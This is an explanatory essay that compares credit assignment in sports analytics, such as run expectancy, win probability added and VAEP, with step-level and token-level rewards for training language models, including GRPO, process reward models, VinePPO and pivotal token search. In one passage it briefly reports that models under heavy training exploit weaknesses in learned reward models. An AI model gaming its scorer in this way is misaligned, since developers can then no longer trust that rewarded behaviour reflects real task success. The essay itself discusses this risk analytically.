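# Crediting Single Actions: What Sports Analytics Can Teach About Step-by-Step Rewards for Language Models

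## What do a play in a game and a step in a model's answer have in common?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many actions contributed to a single result. An American football team runs dozens of plays and then wins or loses. A language model writes out many steps and then gives an answer that is right or wrong. The result is easy to record in both cases, but it doesn't show which actions mattered. A team can win despite a bad third quarter, and a model can reach the right answer after making a mistake and correcting it.

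Sports analysts have worked on crediting single actions for decades. Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023), in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*, trace one line of this work to 1963, when George Lindsey used baseball records to estimate how many runs a team could expect from each situation in an inning. Developers of language models met the problem when they took up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, collected 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

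### One vocabulary for both

The two fields already share a notation. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, used it for a football coach's choice on fourth down, and Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used it for a model writing text. (A football team gets four tries, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and earns four more if it succeeds.)

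A *state* is the situation at one moment. Sandholtz and colleagues describe a football state by who has the ball, which down it is, where the ball lies, and how many yards the team still needs. To keep the number of states manageable, they leave out the score and the clock, though coaches consider both. For a model, the state is the question plus everything it has written so far. An *action* is the next move. In football, it is a run, a pass or a kick. For a model, it is the next token (a word or a fragment of one) or, more coarsely, the next step of working. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every possible next token. Football has no single policy, so Sandholtz and colleagues assume that after the decision under study the teams play as the league average would.

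The *state value* is the expected final result from a given point. Football analysts measure it in points or as a chance of winning; for a model it is usually the chance of ending with a correct answer. The table shows two failed attempts. One is a possession that starts 75 yards from the goal line. The other is a model's answer to this question: 24 pupils need 3 notebooks each, notebooks come in packs of 8 at 5 dollars a pack, and delivery costs 6 dollars, so what is the bill? The right answer is 51 dollars. The expected points are real averages from a 1971 study by Carter and Machol, which Baumer and colleagues reprint. The possession, the model's answer and the model's chances of answering correctly are invented.

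| | Play | Expected points after it | Change | Step | Chance of a correct answer after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First down, 75 yards out | 0.236 | | The question | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 20-yard pass | 1.538 | +1.302 | 24 × 3 = 72 notebooks | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 10-yard run | 2.392 | +0.854 | 72 ÷ 8 = 9 packs | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 30-yard pass | 4.572 | +2.180 | 9 × 5 = 54 dollars | 0.10 | −0.85 |
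| 4 | Interception, run back to near midfield | −1.538 | −6.110 | 54 + 6 = 60 dollars | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Expected points here means the value of the next score, with the opponents' scores counted as negative. The last football figure is below zero because the opponents now have the ball in a decent position.

The "change" columns hold the idea that the two fields have in common. Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018), in *nflWAR*, value a football play as the state value after it minus the state value before it. (When the value is a chance of winning, analysts call this difference win probability added.) In reinforcement learning the corresponding quantity is the *advantage*: how much better an action is than the average action the policy would take at that point. For a step of text that earns no reward of its own, the formula that Kazemnejad and colleagues give reduces to the same subtraction:

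$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the state value before the action and $V(s_{t+1})$ the value after it.

The formulas match, but the change in value means something slightly different in each case. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the change is exactly the token's advantage, provided both values are right. In football, the same sensible pass may end in a touchdown or an interception, so the change on a single play reflects both the quality of the choice and luck. The advantage of the choice is the average change over many such plays. A model that calls outside tools is closer to the football case, because the tools may time out or return something unexpected.

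The amount that the analyst subtracts is the *baseline*, which is needed because raw output misleads. Yurko and colleagues point out that a three-yard gain on third down earns a new set of downs with two yards to go, but not with seven. Football baselines usually describe an average team. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (2024) sets out the convention that an average offence faces an average defence. A language model's baseline normally describes that particular model. A half-finished proof may be hopeless for a small model and routine for a large one, so the value of a state changes when the policy changes.

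One way to estimate the chance of a correct answer after step 2 is to give the model its own first two steps and let it finish the answer 20 times. Each continuation to the end is a *rollout*, and if 19 of the 20 reach 51 dollars, the estimate is 0.95. When Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for competition mathematics problems, most steps had little or no advantage over the step before. In one of their sample answers, a single step was decisive, and the model always finished correctly after it.

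An *outcome reward* is one score for the finished attempt, here 0 because the total is wrong. A *dense reward* scores many individual steps or tokens, and a *process reward model* (PRM) produces such scores by reading the question and the earlier steps and then rating the next one. What the rating means depends on the training labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's expected contribution to the final answer from labels for its local correctness. The two can disagree, as in step 4 of the table, where the sum 54 + 6 = 60 is correct but lowers the model's chance of a right answer from 0.10 to zero.

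### The same credit for every token

Much current training doesn't use dense rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns using tools such as a search engine or a code runner.

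The procedure is short. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and a checking program or a reward model scores each of them. The training code then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is the credit that every token in that answer receives. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.

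Suppose the model answers the notebook question eight times and gets it right six times. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer receives +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. In the failed answer above, the incorrect step 9 × 5 = 54 and the correct step 24 × 3 = 72 both receive −1.73.

DeepSeek's researchers accepted this coarseness to save computation. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the state value at every token. GRPO avoids this by using the group mean as the baseline, but that mean estimates the state value only at the start of the answer.

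Rewarding only the final result has worked well for single answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO to train a model with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Averaging probably explains much of this gain. A useful step appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so its credit adds up over thousands of groups, while the credit of irrelevant tokens roughly cancels.

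That averaging works much less well for agents, whose tasks are longer. In Zhang's survey, a grade-school mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, while a SWE-bench task, in which the agent repairs real software, takes from 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make such a task fail, and the dozens of sensible turns that follow then receive the same penalty. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that uniform credit can also reinforce mistakes made during a successful attempt. The problem grows with length because a single reward has to supervise more turns, as Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Credit*. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns,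 but warns elsewhere in the survey that no universal multiplier holds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The model also learns nothing from the outcomes when all the attempts in a group get the same score, because every $A_i$ is then zero, as *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out. On a hard task where all eight attempts fail, an attempt that nearly succeeded counts the same as one that went wrong at once. When *ProCAP* added credit for single turns to GRPO, average scores on three agent benchmarks rose by 4.1 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 9.9 points for one with 9 billion. This is decent evidence that flat credit wastes useful information, though part of the gain may come from the extra information provided by a second language model that judges the turns.

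Scoring turns one at a time isn't straightforward either. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent told to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks a second playlist on which it had already seen the song. The turn made progress but ignored information the agent already had, and giving it a single score requires deciding how much each of those counts.

### How far the comparison goes

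The following pairs line up the two fields.

| Sport | Language model | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Attempt at one task | Close: each ends in one recorded result |
| Play | Step, or one turn of an agent | Close, although someone must decide where a step begins and ends |
| Win probability | Chance of a correct answer from this point | Close: both are state values |
| Player | Policy, or a type of step | Loose: a single policy usually makes every move in an attempt |
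| Season | Fresh set of problems, or a retrained scorer | Loose: a new season changes players, opponents and luck all at once |

The top three rows rest on shared mathematics. The bottom two are proposed analogies, and no published study seems to have applied the checks used on sports player ratings to a reward model. The "player" row has two candidates because the obvious one, the whole policy, is not very useful. Developers can measure a policy's quality by counting its correct answers. They can learn more by asking whether a type of step, such as an early search or a check of earlier working, tends to deserve the credit it gets. The "season" row also covers two questions: whether a scorer rates that type of step the same way on new problems, and whether a second scorer, trained separately, would give similar ratings.

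Three differences limit what can carry over.

A developer can restart a model's answer partway through by feeding the unfinished text back in, but nobody can replay the fourth quarter of a football game twenty times from the same snap. Football analysts instead look up what happened to other teams in similar situations and hope that the situations were similar enough. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on restarting. If several continuations share a beginning and end differently, the difference must come from what the model did after the split. Restarting is harder with agents. Jung and colleagues restore the agent's whole environment before and after a chosen stretch of turns and compare the success rates, but only for selected stretches, because restoring every state and playing each one out takes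 a lot of computation. Live web pages also change between visits, and some actions can't be undone. These comparisons are therefore hardest to run on the long tasks where uniform credit does the most harm.

Sports scores mostly describe people, while rewards in training change the policy they score. Sports ratings and models do influence behaviour over the years, and Baumer and colleagues credit statistical analysis with persuading football coaches to punt less often on fourth down. In training, the influence is immediate and deliberate. Every update changes the policy and therefore the state values, so the scorer can become out of date. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, and describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

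Models are also optimised against a score far more intensively than athletes are. The competition-mathematics run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. By comparison, Yurko and colleagues built their expected-points model on 304,896 plays from eight regular seasons of the entire National Football League. A player who learns what a rating rewards can adjust a few habits between games, but still has coaches and team-mates who want to win. Training adjusts a policy only to raise its score and meet whatever constraints the developers add, and over millions of attempts it will find weaknesses in the scorer that no athlete would have time to look for. DeepSeek's researchers declined to use learned reward models for the reasoning part of that training, whether for outcomes or for steps, because they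 had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

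## How do analysts divide a game's result among its plays?

To credit a play with the change in state value, an analyst needs a value for every state, and the oldest way to get one is to count. In a half-inning of baseball, one team bats until three of its players are out, and a batter scores a run by getting round three bases and back home. For his 1963 study, Lindsey sorted plays from the 1959 and 1960 major-league seasons into 24 states, one for each combination of occupied bases (eight) and outs (none, one or two). He then averaged the runs that teams went on to score in the rest of the half-inning. These are some of his averages, as Baumer and colleagues reprint them:

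| Runners on base | None out | One out | Two out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.461 | 0.243 | 0.102 |
| First | 0.813 | 0.498 | 0.219 |
| Second | 1.194 | 0.671 | 0.297 |
| First, second and third | 2.220 | 1.642 | 0.823 |

A play is worth the runs that score on it, plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state before. A single that opens the inning takes the team from 0.461 to 0.813 expected runs, so it is worth +0.352. A strikeout in the same state is worth −0.218. A home run in that state is worth exactly 1, because it scores one run and leaves the state unchanged.

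Analysts can use numbers like these to test old habits such as the sacrifice bunt, in which the batter accepts an out to move a runner from first to second. With nobody out, a successful bunt lowers the team's expected runs from 0.813 to 0.671, a loss of 0.142. Later analysts also concluded that the bunt is rarely worthwhile, though it makes more sense with a weak hitter at bat.

The values are for average teams in a particular period, so they go out of date. Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* describes a current version, which adjusts the tables for each season's scoring and for the ballpark.

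Carter and Machol's 1971 football values came from the same kind of counting. They divided the field into ten-yard strips and averaged the next score after a first down in each strip. Their table covers only first downs. If a team on third down 45 yards from the goal line needed two yards, the three-yard gain gives it a first down 42 yards out, worth about 2.6 points by their figures. If it needed seven, the same gain leaves it facing fourth down, for which the table has no value.

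Yurko and colleagues filled the gap with a regression model that takes account of the down, the yards to go, the field position and the time left in the half. The model estimates the probability of seven possible next scores, from a touchdown (+7) through no score (0) to an opponent's touchdown (−7). The expected points are the average of those scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EP = \sum_y y \cdot P(Y = y \mid X)$$

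where $y$ is the points value of an outcome and $X$ is the situation. When the researchers tested the model on seasons that they had left out of the fitting, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

Basketball has no downs or outs to separate one state from the next. Cervone and colleagues, whose work Baumer and colleagues describe, used recordings of every player's position to estimate a possession's expected points from moment to moment. In a Miami Heat possession from November 2013, the estimate rose from about 1.0 at the start to 1.276 by the time Mario Chalmers released a three-point shot, which he missed.

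### Why the credits add up to the result

Win probability added (WPA) applies the same subtraction to the chance of winning. Lindsey estimated win probabilities for baseball in 1961, and in 1970 Mills and Mills used changes in these probabilities to rate players. If a single in the ninth inning raises the batting team's chance of winning from 71% to 87%, the batter receives +0.16 and the defence −0.16. Baseball Reference assigns all of the −0.16 to the pitcher, though it admits that the fielders surely deserve a share.

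Let $W_0$ be a team's estimated chance of winning before the first play and $W_t$ its chance after play $t$. Adding up the credits for all $T$ plays gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W_t - W_{t-1}) = (W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + \dots + (W_T - W_{T-1}) = W_T - W_0$$

In the sum of a team's credits, every estimate between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last estimate minus the first. The last estimate, $W_T$, is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If both teams start at 50%, as they do in Yurko and colleagues' model, the winner's credits sum to +0.5 and the loser's to −0.5.

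A football playoff game from January 2018 shows this cancellation. The Minnesota Vikings' estimated chance of beating the New Orleans Saints was 0.869 after the first quarter, 0.941 at half-time, 0.742 after the third quarter and 0.253 when they began their last possession with ten seconds left. They won with a 61-yard touchdown as time ran out. The changes are +0.072, −0.199, −0.489 and +0.747, which add up to 0.131, the difference between 0.869 and 1. The four changes in the failed answer to the notebook question also add up to the final reward minus the starting chance, which is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80.

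This property is convenient, but it doesn't show that the division is fair. The total depends only on the starting estimate and the final result, so an analyst who filled in the intermediate estimates at random would get the same total. The division is only as good as the intermediate estimates, which are noisy.

### Runs, wins or the next goal

A play's rating can depend on which outcome analysts value. Lindsey also recorded how often teams failed to score at all. Teams scored at least once 39.6% of the time with a runner on first and nobody out, and 39.0% of the time with a runner on second and one out. So the bunt that lowers expected runs by 0.142 lowers the chance of scoring by only 0.6 percentage points, which makes it nearly harmless when a team needs just one run.

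Baumer and colleagues give a case in which the two measures point in opposite directions. In the bottom of the ninth inning of a tied game, with runners on first and third and nobody out, the batting team can expect 1.94 runs and has an 87% chance of scoring the one run that wins. If the pitcher deliberately walks the next batter, the bases fill and expected runs rise to 2.22. The chance of scoring, however, falls to 82%, because the defence can now put out the lead runner simply by getting the ball to home plate ahead of him. By expected runs the walk is a blunder, and by the chance of winning it is a good move. (Lindsey's percentages for these two states come from only 119 and 92 cases, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. The logic doesn't depend on it.)

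Crediting plays by how much they change the chance of winning also has a drawback, because the credit then depends on the score and the clock. In the 2018 Super Bowl, the Philadelphia Eagles scored a touchdown on fourth down from the one-yard line just before half-time. In Yurko and colleagues' model, the position before the play was worth 2.78 expected points, so the touchdown added 7 − 2.78 = 4.22 expected points. It also raised the probability of winning by 0.127. In a very one-sided game, the same touchdown would still add several expected points but would barely change the probability of winning.

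That makes WPA a good record of how a game turned and a poor guide to ability. The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added* argues that WPA "measures the story and not the value", partly because players don't get equal shares of the important moments. (Analysts measure that importance with a leverage index.)

Soccer analysts have a further reason to avoid valuing wins. Jesse, Tom and colleagues (2020), in *Our thoughts on American Soccer Analysis' g+ metric*, put the average match at roughly 2.7 goals in 2,000 actions, so most actions have hardly any visible connection with the result. American Soccer Analysis' *Goals Added* uses single possessions because the whole game is too big a unit. Its target is the possession's expected goals, the estimated chance that its shots go in, rather than whether a goal followed. Because shots are about ten times as common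 as goals, Jesse and colleagues suspect that this target lets a model learn from less data. They warn, however, that the same information may go into both the target and the prediction, which would make the model look better than it is.

*Forecasting Events in Soccer Matches Through Language* (Mendes-Neves, Meireles and Mendes-Moreira, 2024) compares several values for a single shot, Barcelona's 93rd-minute goal that completed a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017. The shot was worth +0.83 goals by VAEP, a method that looks only a few actions ahead. It was worth nothing in expected league points (three for a win and one for a draw), because Barcelona had already won. With the score reset to 0–0, the same shot was worth 1.727 league points. An explanation of why Barcelona won can leave out the third goal, but the goal still matters to a club thinking of signing the scorer.

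### Expected threat and VAEP

Expected threat, which Karun Singh introduced in 2019, is the simplest of the common short-range methods. It divides the pitch into zones and values each one by the probability that a possession there leads to a goal. Analysts estimate these values from past matches, using how often players in each zone shoot and score, how often they move the ball instead, and where it goes. A zone's value depends on the values of the zones the ball may reach next, so analysts have to solve for all the values together. A pass is worth the value of the zone where it ends minus the value of the zone where it began.

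VAEP stands for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, built it to cover every action on the ball, and they distinguish 21 types, such as passes, dribbles, tackles, shots and saves. They define the state after an action by that action and the two before it. The model receives three groups of features:

- For each of the three actions: its type, its result, the body part used, where it began and ended, and the time in the match.
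- Quantities calculated from these: the distance and angle to the goal, how far each action moved the ball, the distance and time between consecutive actions, and whether possession changed.
- The score: each team's goals so far and the difference, because a team that is ahead tends to defend.

Two models use these features to estimate the probability that the team in possession will score within the next ten actions and the probability that it will concede within them. The researchers chose ten from their knowledge of the game and some preliminary experiments. Each training example carries the label 1 if the event happened within the window and 0 if it didn't. The value of action $a_i$ is then

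$$V(a_i) = \Delta P_{\text{scores}}(a_i) - \Delta P_{\text{concedes}}(a_i)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the probability after the action minus the probability before it, from the point of view of the player's own team. A value of +0.05 means that the action is worth a twentieth of a goal. For a player's rating, Decroos and colleagues add up the values of his actions and scale the total to 90 minutes of play.

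Here is the whole attack that led to Barcelona's third goal:

| Player | Action | Chance of scoring after it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busquets | Pass to the right | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Messi | Pass back to Busquets | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Busquets | Through ball to Messi | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Messi | Dribble past a defender | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| Messi | Pass backwards, out of the crowd | 0.17 | +0.09 |
| Vidal | Shot, goal | 1.00 | +0.83 |

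Messi's second pass moved the ball away from the goal, so a measure of ground gained would count it as a loss. VAEP rates it the most valuable action before the shot, because it more than doubled the chance of scoring. The six values sum to 0.97, which is 1 minus the starting chance of 0.03. Over a whole match, some of the changes don't cancel in the sum, because the VAEP code, in a copy on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, sets the previous chance of scoring to zero after a goal or a long pause.

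Expected threat and VAEP can disagree widely about a single action. *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer* (Jesse, Tom and colleagues, 2019) analysed a through ball by Manchester City's Aymeric Laporte that led to a goal two actions later. The pass raised expected threat by 0.065, from 0.013 to 0.078, and VAEP's state value by 0.330, from 0.037 to 0.368. This example isn't typical, since expected threat on average gives more credit than VAEP to through balls near the penalty area. Expected threat ignores tackles, the risk of conceding, and dribbles that stay inside one zone, but its advantage is that anyone can see where a value came from.

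Nobody knows what a pass was truly worth, so Decroos and colleagues couldn't check their action values directly. Instead, they tested the underlying probabilities on 11,565 matches from seven European leagues, training the models on earlier seasons and predicting later ones. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. For scoring, VAEP's Brier score was 0.01376, against 0.01632 for always predicting the average rate of 1.5%, an improvement of 16%. For conceding, the scores were 0.00547 and 0.00564, an improvement of only 3%, so the defensive half of the formula has weaker support than the attacking half. The conceding model still distinguished risky states from safe ones fairly well. Given one state that led to a goal against and one that didn't, it rated the first as riskier 73% of the time.

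The researchers also compared rankings of Premier League players for 2017/18. VAEP's top ten included Eden Hazard and Riyad Mahrez, neither of whom made the top ten by goals, assists or the two combined. VAEP's ten players had a combined market value of €1,110 million, against €947 million for the top ten by goals plus assists. This is weak evidence, because market prices also reflect age and fame, and clubs may overpay for the same things that a rating overvalues.

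### What changes when the sport changes

In handball, two teams of seven throw the ball around an indoor court and score far more often than soccer teams do. Broermann, Mueller and colleagues (2026) adapted both methods to handball in *H-VAEP and H-xT*, using five seasons of data from Germany's top league. In the seasons held back for testing, 17.3% of game states were followed by a goal within ten actions, compared with 1.5% in soccer.

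They kept VAEP's formula and its ten-action window but changed several inputs. Exact scores made poor features because high-scoring games produce many different scorelines, each of which is rare in the data. The researchers replaced them with a few broad categories, from far behind to far ahead. They described a shooting position by the angle between the lines from the ball to the two goalposts. They also added the time since the team won the ball, which separates fast breaks from slow attacks. This time can also signal that a shot is coming, because handball's rules penalise a team that keeps the ball without attacking.

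These changes helped only a little. The soccer version, with its original features and settings, cut the Brier score for scoring from 0.14292 (always predicting the average rate) to 0.11461. The new features, a different learning algorithm and some tuning together lowered it to 0.11220. The original soccer version therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total improvement.

Expected threat needed a more thorough redesign for handball. A handball court has curved lines six and nine metres from each goal, and coaches found a rectangular grid unintuitive because it cut across these lines. Broermann and colleagues drew zones that follow the curves and merged the whole defensive half into a single zone. They simulated 1,000 seasons by resampling matches to see how much the zone values would vary by chance. At the same tolerance for error, the curved layout supported 67 zones, compared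 with 45 for the grid.

Broermann and colleagues, the handball researchers, also turned down a more accurate model. They described the state by the last three actions, although using the last six predicted goals slightly better. Longer sequences made it easier to work out which team was playing, and a model that can recognise a strong team may value a pass highly because that team made it.

### Credit for the decision or for its result

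Vidal's shot earned +0.83 because it went in. If he had missed, VAEP would have given him −0.17 for the same choice. Over many such shots, a player who scores 17% of the time gains nothing, because the gains (0.17 × 0.83) and losses (0.83 × 0.17) cancel out. The credit for creating the chance stays with the players who built the attack, which seems right. But the value of any single shot mostly reflects finishing skill and luck. KU Leuven's *Exploring how VAEP values actions* describes a tool for altering past plays. When a user moves a scoring shot by Manchester City's Gabriel Jesus further from the net, its value rises above the original 0.58 because scoring from there is harder, so even a reckless long shot gets a high value if it goes in.

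Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. socceraction's *Atomic-VAEP*, part of the documentation for the VAEP software, accepts that results matter when the aim is to measure what a player contributed to a match, but notes that a good pass can fail because the receiver wasn't paying attention. Atomic-VAEP removes the result from the description of each action and treats giving and receiving a pass as separate actions. A shot then earns roughly its chance of going in, and a few lucky goals have less effect on a player's rating.

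Mendes-Neves, Meireles and Mendes-Moreira (2022), in *Valuing Players Over Time*, built two versions of VAEP to separate a player's choice of action from its execution. The outcome-aware version includes five features that reveal how an action turned out: whether it succeeded, the distance and angle to the goal from where the ball ended up, and how close the ball came to the post and to the crossbar. The intent version omits these features, so two shots that differ only in them receive the same value, even if one goes in and the other goes over the bar. The difference between a player's two ratings reflects both how well he executed his choices and how lucky he was.

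The name "intent" overstates what the model estimates, which is what an action of that kind usually leads to in that situation. The model doesn't compare the action with the player's other options. A striker who shoots from a promising position gets a good intent value even if an unmarked team-mate was standing in front of an open goal. The data don't show that team-mate, because he never touched the ball.

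### Players away from the ball

Players spend more than 98% of their time on the pitch away from the ball, according to Mendes-Neves and colleagues' 2024 paper. A forward whose run draws two defenders away gets no credit under VAEP, and neither does a defender who prevents a pass by standing in the right place. Decroos and colleagues acknowledge that defending often consists of stopping opponents from getting the ball at all. Broermann and colleagues left defensive specialists out of their handball ratings because the tracking system doesn't yet recognise defensive actions.

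These omissions also distort the credit other players receive. Because the changes in value add up to the result, the value of the forward's run goes to whoever passed or shot next.

Analysts who have the positions of all 22 players can try to value movement directly. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, did so with 95 matches from Japan's top soccer league. Their model estimates a value for every action open to a player, including the ones he didn't take. A player without the ball can run in any of eight directions or stay put. An earlier method that valued each player independently rated running forward highest in 99.21% of such situations, which is implausible. With the new model, no direction ranked highest in more than 17.63% of them.

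Recommending varied runs is an improvement on "always run forward", but variety doesn't show that the recommended runs are good. Across 20 teams, the new model's average values had a weak positive correlation with expected goals over the season (0.29), whereas the older method's correlation was negative (−0.37). Ide and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive only. They chose the weights in the reward by judgement. One part of the reward goes to every attacker whenever the ball is in the final third of the pitch, whoever got it there, and all the defenders share a single team reward. The model therefore has to estimate each player's contribution from rewards that mostly don't distinguish between team-mates.

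## How do language model methods divide a reward among steps and tokens?

A baseball analyst can look up the value of having a runner on first with nobody out, because that situation has occurred in thousands of innings. Most of a language model's half-finished answers have never occurred before, so developers can't look up their values. Instead, they ask people to judge the steps, have a model finish the answer many times, train a scorer on final results alone, or replace a step and see what changes.

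### Labels from people and from rollouts

Early process reward models learned from human labels, such as those in PRM800K, a data set in which people marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang et al., 2026) explains why researchers usually look for the first error and stop there. Later steps build on the error, so it's unclear what it would mean to call one of them correct. In the notebook answer, a labeller would accept the first two steps and stop at 9 × 5 = 54.

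Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts. A language model called the completer starts from the end of a step and finishes the solution $N$ times. Hard estimation labels the step good if at least one completion reaches the right answer, while soft estimation labels it with the share of completions that do. A process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict these labels, so it can score new answers without rollouts.

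Hard estimation tends to label a mistake as a good step if the model can recover from it. After the wrong third step of the notebook answer, the model still had a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer. With eight completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so hard estimation would label this wrong step as good more often than not.

A soft label estimates the state value after a step, so it corresponds to a team's win probability, not to WPA. A trivial step therefore gets a high label if the answer is already promising, and a sound step gets a low one if the answer is already likely to fail. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, 2y and their sum for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The model wrote 153,770 for 3x instead of 153,870, doubled y correctly, and carried the first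 error into the total. The researchers cut the answer off after each step and generated ten completions. A completion that keeps the wrong figure for 3x will almost certainly fail, so the correct doubling is likely to get a low label as well.

Later methods tried to make such labels easier to produce or less noisy. OmegaPRM (2024) used a tree search to select which solutions to label, and SCAN (2026) corrects noisy labels using the confidence of the model that generated the data. Labeling still takes considerable computation. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimate that one series of PRMs took roughly three million rollouts, plus complex filtering. A PRM also only predicts the results of rollouts, so Zhang treats its scores as a proxy for credit until they are checked against actual continuations or interventions.

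### Rollouts as advantages

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues did without a PRM and used the rollouts directly. At the end of each step in a training answer, the current policy writes $K$ continuations. Their average reward is the estimated state value, and the change in that value is the step's advantage:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k) \qquad\qquad \hat{A}(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

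Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation and $R(\eta_k)$ is its reward. The step's own reward, $r(s_t, a_t)$, is zero until the answer ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which the researchers set to 1. Every token in a step gets the same credit as the step, so each token in the third step of the notebook answer would get −0.85. The method uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the policy on them.

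Because the continuations come from the current policy, the estimates don't go out of date as a stored PRM's can. They are correct on average for any $K$, although a small $K$ makes them noisy. The value network in ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization did much worse. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to rank alternative next steps, it was barely better than guessing, which may explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping it.

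The researchers compared the methods on two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO beat both Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO. It reached their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though each update usually took longer. The comparison with Proximal Policy Optimization is particularly informative because the two methods differed only in how they estimated advantages. But mathematics answers are easy to restart, and research has since moved towards tasks where restarting is harder. Of the 56 methods in Zhang's survey, 35 deal wholly or partly with agents.

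### Win probability added for a token

A single token's WPA is likewise the model's chance of a correct answer just after the token minus its chance just before. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to find "pivotal tokens", the few that sharply change the chance of success.

In their example, GPT-4o starts a competition problem with a 31% chance of success. The researchers estimated how this chance changed by sampling 529 completions after each token. The word "negative" turned a likely failure into a likely success, although the model had only a 31% chance of writing it. A few words later, the token "(a", which had a 12% probability, put the answer at risk again. Training on the whole successful answer would reinforce both tokens, especially "(a", because the training method strongly reinforces unlikely tokens in a preferred answer.

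Running hundreds of completions after every token is expensive, so pivotal token search divides the answer recursively:

1. Estimate the chance of success at the start and end of a segment, beginning with the whole answer.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a fixed threshold, $p_{\text{gap}}$, drop the segment.
3. If they differ by more and the segment is a single token, keep that token as pivotal.
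4. Otherwise split the segment and repeat the procedure on each part.

In the GPT-4o example, the threshold is 0.2. Treating each step of the notebook answer as a token shows how the search works. The chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0 over the whole answer, so the search splits the answer in half. The first half raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.95, and the search drops it because the change of 0.15 is below the threshold. The second half lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0, so the search splits it again, keeps the third step (−0.85) and drops the fourth (−0.10). The search never has to estimate the chance of success between the first and second steps, and in a long answer it can skip many more estimates.

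The shortcut fails when large changes cancel each other out. In the Vikings' playoff win, the changes after the first quarter added up to only 0.131, so a search over the last three quarters would stop immediately and miss the winning touchdown. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

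They turned the pivotal tokens into training data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. Here each text is a single token. Given the question and the answer so far, the model learns to prefer a token that raises the chance of success to one that lowers it. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions.

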